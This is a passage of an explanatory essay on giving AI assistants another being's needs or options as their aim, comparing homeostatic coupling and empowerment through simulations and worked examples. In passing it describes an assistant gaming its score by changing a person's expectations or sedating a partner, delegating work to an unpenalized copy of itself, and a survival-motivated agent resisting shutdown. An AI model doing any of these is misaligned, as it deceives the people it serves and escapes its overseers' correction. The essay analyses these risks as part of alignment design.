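On that reading, the assistant serves people's goals much as the machines in Russell's assistance games do. The proposal may still be useful, since probabilities can represent wishes that conflict or vary in strength. But it can't help Flint with a tree, because a tree has no wishes.

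A designer could keep the definition goal-free by taking the model from people who live well, as a doctor does with a growth chart. The assistant would then have no reason to change the woman's expectations, because they would not affect the score. But it would skip the proposal's first step, inferring her own model of the world, and it might keep sending visitors to a hermit who is content alone.

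## Giving an AI assistant another system's needs or options as its aim

The assistant with the First Law aim could improve its score by changing what the woman expected. An assistant that worked from her bodily needs would find it harder to improve its score this way, because telling her that her friends are busy doesn't change how much water she needs. In *homeostatic coupling*, an agent counts another system's deviation from its set-points as part of the agent's own deviation. In a rival approach, the assistant ignores the person's needs and tries to widen her options. Neither approach requires the assistant to know what she wants.

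### Sharing food

Capuchin monkeys sometimes let a neighbour on the other side of a mesh have some of their food. Yoshida and Man built a minimal simulation of this. One agent, the possessor, has food and at each step either eats or passes it to a partner, who can do nothing. Each agent's energy is high or low. High energy drops to low with probability 0.1 per step, and low energy stays low until the agent gets food.

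An agent's drive is minus the logarithm of a desired probability, which is 0.95 for high energy and 0.05 for low. The drive is therefore 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. (This makes it a surprise score, with a preferred distribution that the designers wrote down.) With coupling, the possessor's total drive is

D = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

Suppose the possessor's energy is high and the partner's is low. If the possessor eats, its energy is sure to stay high. If it passes the food, its energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low, which would raise its drive by 2.94, so the expected rise is 0.29. An uncoupled possessor gains nothing from passing to offset this rise. A coupled possessor's total drive includes half of the partner's, so feeding the partner lowers that total by 1.47, and passing is better. When both agents are low, eating lowers the total by 2.94 and passing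 by only 1.47, so even a coupled possessor eats first.

Yoshida and Man trained agents 20 times under each of four conditions. Possessors rarely passed food if they had no information about their partner, or if they could see the partner's energy but were not coupled to it. Coupled possessors shared food and kept both agents alive for long periods. Those that could not see the partner's energy passed food very often, apparently supplying more than the partner needed to be safe. Those that could see it were more likely to pass food when the partner's energy was low.

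The simulation restarted whenever either agent's energy stayed low for ten steps in a row, so letting the partner starve also ended the episode for the possessor. This did not make uncoupled agents share. One likely reason is that their reward was a *fall* in drive. A well-fed agent's drive cannot fall any further, so it loses no reward when the episode ends.

The results were similar in two larger worlds. In the first, the possessor had to fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it to a partner trapped at the other end. In the second, both agents moved around a field, and each occasionally had an accident that left it unable to move until its partner brought food. Coupled agents learned to bring their partners food.

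These agents could read each other's energy directly, which a real helper usually can't. Yoshida and Man therefore gave each agent an "expression", a list of five numbers that depended on its energy. The possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own expression, then applied the same rule to its partner. In the corridor, pairs with coupling and sight lasted about 2,800 steps when the possessor had learned this rule and about 1,200 when it had not. Without coupling, they lasted about 340 steps even with the rule. The method works because both agents express the same state in the same way, so it would not work for something that expresses its state differently, such as a tree. A helper that judges need by expression could also make the need seem smaller by changing the expression, for example with a sedative, but these agents could not do this.

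### What happens inside a helping agent

Learned agents are hard to inspect, so Sanyal built a simpler agent by hand in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (2026). The agent's distress is its own energy shortfall plus λ times its partner's, where λ is the strength of the coupling. The agent plans by predicting its own internal state and has no separate reward for its partner's welfare.

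In a one-step task, the possessor starts with an energy of 0.55 and the partner with 0.20. The possessor eats the food if λ is below about 0.91 and passes it if λ is higher. Eating leaves the possessor at 0.79 and the partner at 0.19. Passing leaves them at 0.54 and 0.44, so the possessor ends with 0.25 less energy than if it had eaten, and the partner with 0.25 more.

In a longer task, the possessor has to collect food at one end of a corridor and carry it past a hazard to a partner at the other. Without coupling, it eats the food and then idles while the partner loses energy. With coupling, it delivers the food at step 9 of 18. Coupling lowers the possessor's final energy from 0.745 to 0.605 and raises the partner's from 0.02 to 0.27.

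Sanyal then damaged the agent to test what its helping depended on. A sham operation that left the coupling intact made no difference. The helping stopped when the coupling was switched off or fed an incorrect reading of the partner's energy. The planner and available actions were the same each time, so the helping depended on an accurate signal of the partner's need affecting the agent's own distress.

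Coupling did not always lead to a rescue. When living and moving used little energy, the possessor helped at every coupling strength tested from 0.25 to 1. When energy demands were medium or high, it never helped, even at a strength of 1. The strength needed also varies between tasks. It was 0.91 in the one-step task and at most 0.25 in the easy corridor, while in the example from Yoshida and Man's simulation anything above 0.1 would be enough. A designer therefore can't find a suitable value in one toy world and use it everywhere.

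### The designer's part

These results are not very surprising, since an agent has a reason to feed its partner if its own score includes the partner's hunger, but not otherwise. Sanyal acknowledges that without coupling, information about the partner could not affect the agent's choice, so the experiment doesn't rule out that observation could lead to helping in richer systems. But like Albarracin and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma experiments, it illustrates that an agent can understand others without caring about them.

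The simulations don't test whether meeting the set-points is good for the partner, because the designers supplied the set-points. If Yoshida and Man had assigned the partner's desired probability of 0.95 to low energy, the same coupling would have made the possessor keep the partner hungry. Sanyal's version counts only shortfalls, so it would never detect that a partner had been overfed.

### Several bounded aims

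A coupled assistant could still do damage by pursuing one need at the expense of the others. Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, argues that AI systems should have several aims, each with its own standard for what counts as enough. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) divides these aims into two kinds. Biological needs such as food have a target range, as in the drive. Resources such as money have no natural upper limit, but each extra unit should count for less than the one before.

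Suppose an animal is 4 units short of food and 4 short of water, and an assistant can provide 4 units in total. If the assistant adds up the remaining shortfalls, every division scores the same, because 4 units are always missing. If it squares the shortfalls before adding them, as the drive does, giving only food scores 16 and an even split scores 4 + 4 = 8. An assistant that minimizes the squared total therefore has a reason to attend to both needs.

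A bounded target does not limit how hard an agent will work to secure it. Suppose a pump fails on one day in 1,000, and each failure gives a tree a drive of 9 for that day. The average drive is 0.009, and an independent backup pump would lower it to 0.000009. An assistant whose only aim is to lower the average drive would install the backup, and then a third pump. If it also has to limit its spending and leave room for other plants, it will stop much sooner. This supports Pihlakas's case for several aims, though those aims protect only what they cover.

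If the assistant is penalized for its own effort, it might also delegate by running a copy of itself without that penalty and letting the copy do the work. To prevent this, the designers would have to make the assistant count the copy's effects as its own.

### Agents that fail to stop

Bounded aims have also proved hard for some AI systems to follow. Pihlakas tested three standard learning algorithms in small grid worlds, training each for about a million steps. When the only task was to collect food, the best algorithm scored about 19.9, about the same as a set of hand-written rules. When the agent also had to avoid eating too little or too much, and the layout kept changing, all three algorithms scored between about −91 and −92, no better than random actions, which scored −90.75. The hand-written rules scored +8.20, so the task was possible.

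Keeping the layout fixed helped somewhat, raising the best average to about −73. Pihlakas also mentions agents that did well in 95% of trials but failed badly in the other 5%, which would be alarming in a machine that feeds patients.

Learning algorithms can sometimes handle set-points. Yoshida and Man's agents used PPO, one of the three algorithms that failed here, and learned to manage two energy levels in the corridor with the same amount of training. They had a memory, a simpler world and a reward for each fall in drive, and any of these may explain their success.

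In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave similar tasks to two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. A model chose how much to consume at each of 100 steps, while random changes pushed the level of a variable up or down. The model earned 1 point per unit consumed and lost 10 points per unit of distance from the target whenever the level was more than 10 units away. The models usually did well with one variable. With two independent variables, they often started well but then let one go far beyond its target.

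In one run, GPT-4o mini kept the first variable within a few units of its target throughout. But it began adding ever larger amounts to the second, from 15 units at step 31 to 325 at step 99, when the level was nearly 11,000 units too high. That last addition earned 325 points, against a penalty of about 110,000. Doing nothing would have scored far better, so the model was not exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

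Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been continuing the pattern in their recent answers, or falling back on a general tendency to maximize. The steady increase of 5 units at a time in that run fits the first explanation well. Both models were small even by the standards of early 2025, when the project began, so the results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. But a short test with one variable would have missed the problem, so a test of such an assistant should include several needs and run for a long time.

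### Whether vulnerable agents would learn to care

So far, a designer has had to build in concern for the other system. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, argue that this concern could instead grow out of an agent's own vulnerability. They start with an agent that is part of the world it acts on, so damage can affect its senses, movements and ability to choose. It can also reach terminal states, from which it can never act again. They define the agent's "health" as its likelihood of avoiding such states over some period, a definition close to the survival formula.

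An agent that wants to survive in an unpredictable world has a reason to keep many options open. Other agents can limit those options by blocking its way or fighting it for resources, but they can also expand them by sharing information and doing things it can't do alone. Over a long enough period, protecting others may therefore be a good way to protect itself. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that an agent with imperfect control over its own body has no sharp boundary between itself and the world, so it may come to treat reliable partners as part of itself.

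They cite a simulation of an agent and a pet in which the agent's only aim was to keep its future actions and states as varied as possible. When the pet's states were included in what the agent represented, the agent gave up some of its own freedom so that the pet could move around more. Yoshida and Man's experiment, which they also cite, supports their argument less well. Its uncoupled agents shared a fate with their partners and still let them starve. Care appeared only when the designers wrote the partner's need into the agent's drive. Care in the pet simulation likewise depended on including the pet's states.

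Vulnerability also doesn't seem to be enough to produce care in nature. A wolf is mortal, can be injured and depends on deer to survive, but it does not look after individual deer. Care that rests on mutual dependence is least reliable for those who have little to offer in return, such as an unconscious patient or an old tree. Such care may also weaken as a machine becomes more capable and needs people less.

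Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to survive might resist being shut down, but argue that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous. They add that a vulnerable agent may be easier to correct because it shares some of our priorities. They offer no experiment comparing the two kinds of agent. It seems safer to give an assistant its patient's needs as an aim without giving it needs of its own. With the weights that Yoshida and Man used, a care robot would weigh its own drive twice as heavily as its patient's.

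### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. It is the main goal-free alternative to coupling, because an assistant can try to increase a person's empowerment without knowing what the person will do with it. The formula is

empowerment = the largest possible value of [H(later state) − H(later state, given the actions)]

where H is entropy and the maximum is over all the ways the person could choose between actions. The first term measures how varied the outcomes could be. The second removes any variety that the person does not control.

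*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a robot that operates four doors. Door A is too small for the person, B and C lead to different places, and D leads to the same place as C. If every door is shut, the person can only stay put, so empowerment is ln 1 = 0. Opening B gives two possible places, or ln 2 = 0.69 nats, and opening C as well gives three, or ln 3 = 1.10 nats. Also opening A or D adds nothing. If a random device chose among the three places instead of the person, the outcomes would be just as varied but empowerment would be zero.

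The empowerment formula needs no goals, but someone has to decide which states count as different. A person can arrange ten books on a shelf in 3,628,800 orders, which gives 15.1 nats of empowerment if every order counts. Opening a cell door onto a thousand different places gives only 6.9 nats, so a robot using this measure would give a prisoner the books instead of opening the door. To avoid this, the designer has to specify that places matter and the order of books does not, and that choice depends on what people generally care about.

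### Helping people whose goals are unknown

Du and colleagues compared empowerment with the usual approach of inferring what someone wants. A simulated person on a grid tried to reach a goal but was trapped by blocks that only the assistant could move. The table gives results from 100 trials in which the person started at the centre with a block on each side.

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
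|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers it from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Increases the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Inferring the person's goal worked best when the list of candidate goals was short and included the right one. Otherwise the assistant sometimes put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new information, so both stayed stuck. The empowering assistant did not guess the goal, so it avoided this problem, but it took longer because it opened routes the person did not need.

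Du and colleagues also ran a study with real people, who steered a simulated spacecraft towards a landing site. Calculating empowerment was too slow for this, so they used a faster substitute, the spread of positions the craft could reach through random actions. The assistant learned to steady the craft, and people landed successfully more often with its help. A steady craft is easier to control no matter where the pilot wants to land, so this task suits the method particularly well.

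*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extended the approach to more complex settings. It uses *effective empowerment*, a measure of how much people's actions influence the future given how they actually behave. The assistant learns to estimate this from experience and tries to keep it high over time. The method did better than earlier ones on harder versions of the block task and could assist a player in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

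Using actual instead of possible behaviour makes the calculation easier, but it also changes what counts as help. An unlocked front door adds nothing to the measure for a man who never leaves his house. If someone does the same thing every day whatever happens, their effective empowerment is zero, because an action that never varies can't account for any variation in the results. An assistant using this measure would have little reason to protect options that people value but rarely use, such as the ability to leave a job.

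The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, increasing effective empowerment over a long enough period raises a guaranteed minimum for how well people achieve their goals on average. One assumption is that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible states of the world, although few people want most of those states. Another is that people can eventually reach any state. The second assumption excludes death and permanent injury, which are among the harms an assistant most needs to prevent and are central to Christov-Moore and colleagues' account.

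### When one person's options cost another's

Options often depend on shared space, so an assistant that empowers one person can disempower another. Suppose two tenants, Ann and Bill, live in a building where a robot can move one cabinet. Ann can reach 2 rooms and Bill can reach 4. If the robot moves the cabinet, Ann will be able to reach 16, but Bill will be shut in his own room. Ann's empowerment would rise from 0.69 to 2.77 nats, and Bill's would fall from 1.39 to 0. A robot that maximized only Ann's empowerment would move the cabinet, even if it had no aim of harming Bill and no information about him.

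Adding the two scores does not protect Bill, because the total rises from 2.08 to 2.77. Maximizing the lower score does protect him, because that score would fall from 0.69 to 0. But if an unconscious tenant lives upstairs, that tenant's empowerment is 0 whatever the robot does. The lowest score is then always 0, so this rule gives the robot no reason to spare Bill.

A fairer aim would give being shut in more weight than gaining extra rooms, while still counting people who aren't the worst off. For example, the robot could add up −1 divided by the number of rooms each person can reach. Leaving the cabinet alone then gives Ann and Bill a combined score of −0.75, and moving it gives −1.06, so the robot leaves it. The unconscious tenant adds −1 to both totals, which doesn't affect the choice. This formula gives a sensible answer here, but other formulas would weigh people's losses and gains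 differently, and choosing between them is a question of fairness that information theory can't settle.

Homeostatic coupling also has to combine people's scores, but it has the advantage that needs can be met in full, so any water Ann doesn't need can go to Bill. Empowerment has no such limit, so an assistant could keep adding to Ann's options forever.

### A locked flat, an unconscious patient and a tree

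The two approaches fail in different cases. Suppose a healthy man is locked in a comfortable three-room flat where a machine supplies his food. All his listed needs are met, so his drive is zero and a coupled assistant has no reason to unlock the door. If going out on a cold day would lower his temperature by half a degree, unlocking it would count as a harm of 0.25. An empowering assistant would let him out. If he could reach 30 places instead of 3, his empowerment would rise from 1.10 to 3.40 nats. The pen and the Homeostatic Room raise the same problem, and empowerment handles it without anyone listing freedom as a need.

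An assistant coupled to an unconscious patient's drive has a reason to treat her, but one that aims to increase her empowerment may not. Suppose her temperature has fallen to 34 °C. Warming her to 37 °C lowers her drive from 9 to 0, so the coupled assistant does it at once. Her empowerment is zero at either temperature because she can't act, so under the second aim the treatment counts only if it gives her a better chance of acting later. If it raises her chance of waking from 20% to 40%, and she could then reach 30 places, the expected gain is 0.2 × ln 30 = 0.68 nats. If she will never wake, nothing the assistant does for her has any value by this measure. The same applies to a dying man too weak to move, even if he is conscious and thirsty.

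Du and colleagues' example of a blocked hallway raises a milder version of this problem. A robot could clear the hallway so that a person can walk down it, or carry the person. They favour clearing the hallway because it leaves the person in control. That is usually right, but someone who can't walk needs to be carried or given a wheelchair.

To help a tree in a drought, a coupled assistant needs only a target for water, which a forester can find by comparing seedlings. An assistant that uses empowerment first needs a list of the tree's actions. If growing a root to the left and growing one to the right count as two actions, and the tree can do neither without water, then watering it adds ln 2 = 0.69 nats. Empowerment therefore correctly counts watering as a benefit to the tree. But a thermostat that can switch a boiler on or off has the same empowerment, so repairing its switch would count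 as an equal benefit to the thermostat. A rock has no actions and scores zero. Coupling avoids the need to decide what a tree's actions are, but the drive also treats thermostats as things that can benefit.

| Case | Coupled to its needs | Aims to empower it |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy man locked in a comfortable flat | Leaves him there | Lets him out |
| Unconscious patient who is too cold | Warms her | Warms her only if it may help her act later |
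| Tree in a drought | Waters it | Depends on what counts as an action |

An assistant could use both measures, but to add them together it would have to decide how much drive a nat of empowerment is worth. In the locked flat, with the figures above, it would open the door if that value was more than about 0.11 units. Pihlakas describes a different rule, proposed by Vamplew and colleagues, under which an agent satisfies its safety aims up to a threshold before pursuing its other aims. An assistant following this rule would keep everyone's bodily needs within safe limits and widen their options as far as those limits allow. It would warm the patient, water the tree and let the man out on a cold day if the weather was not dangerous. But it would stop him from climbing a mountain if the climb was risky enough to cross the threshold, unless it was allowed to ask him whether he wanted to go.
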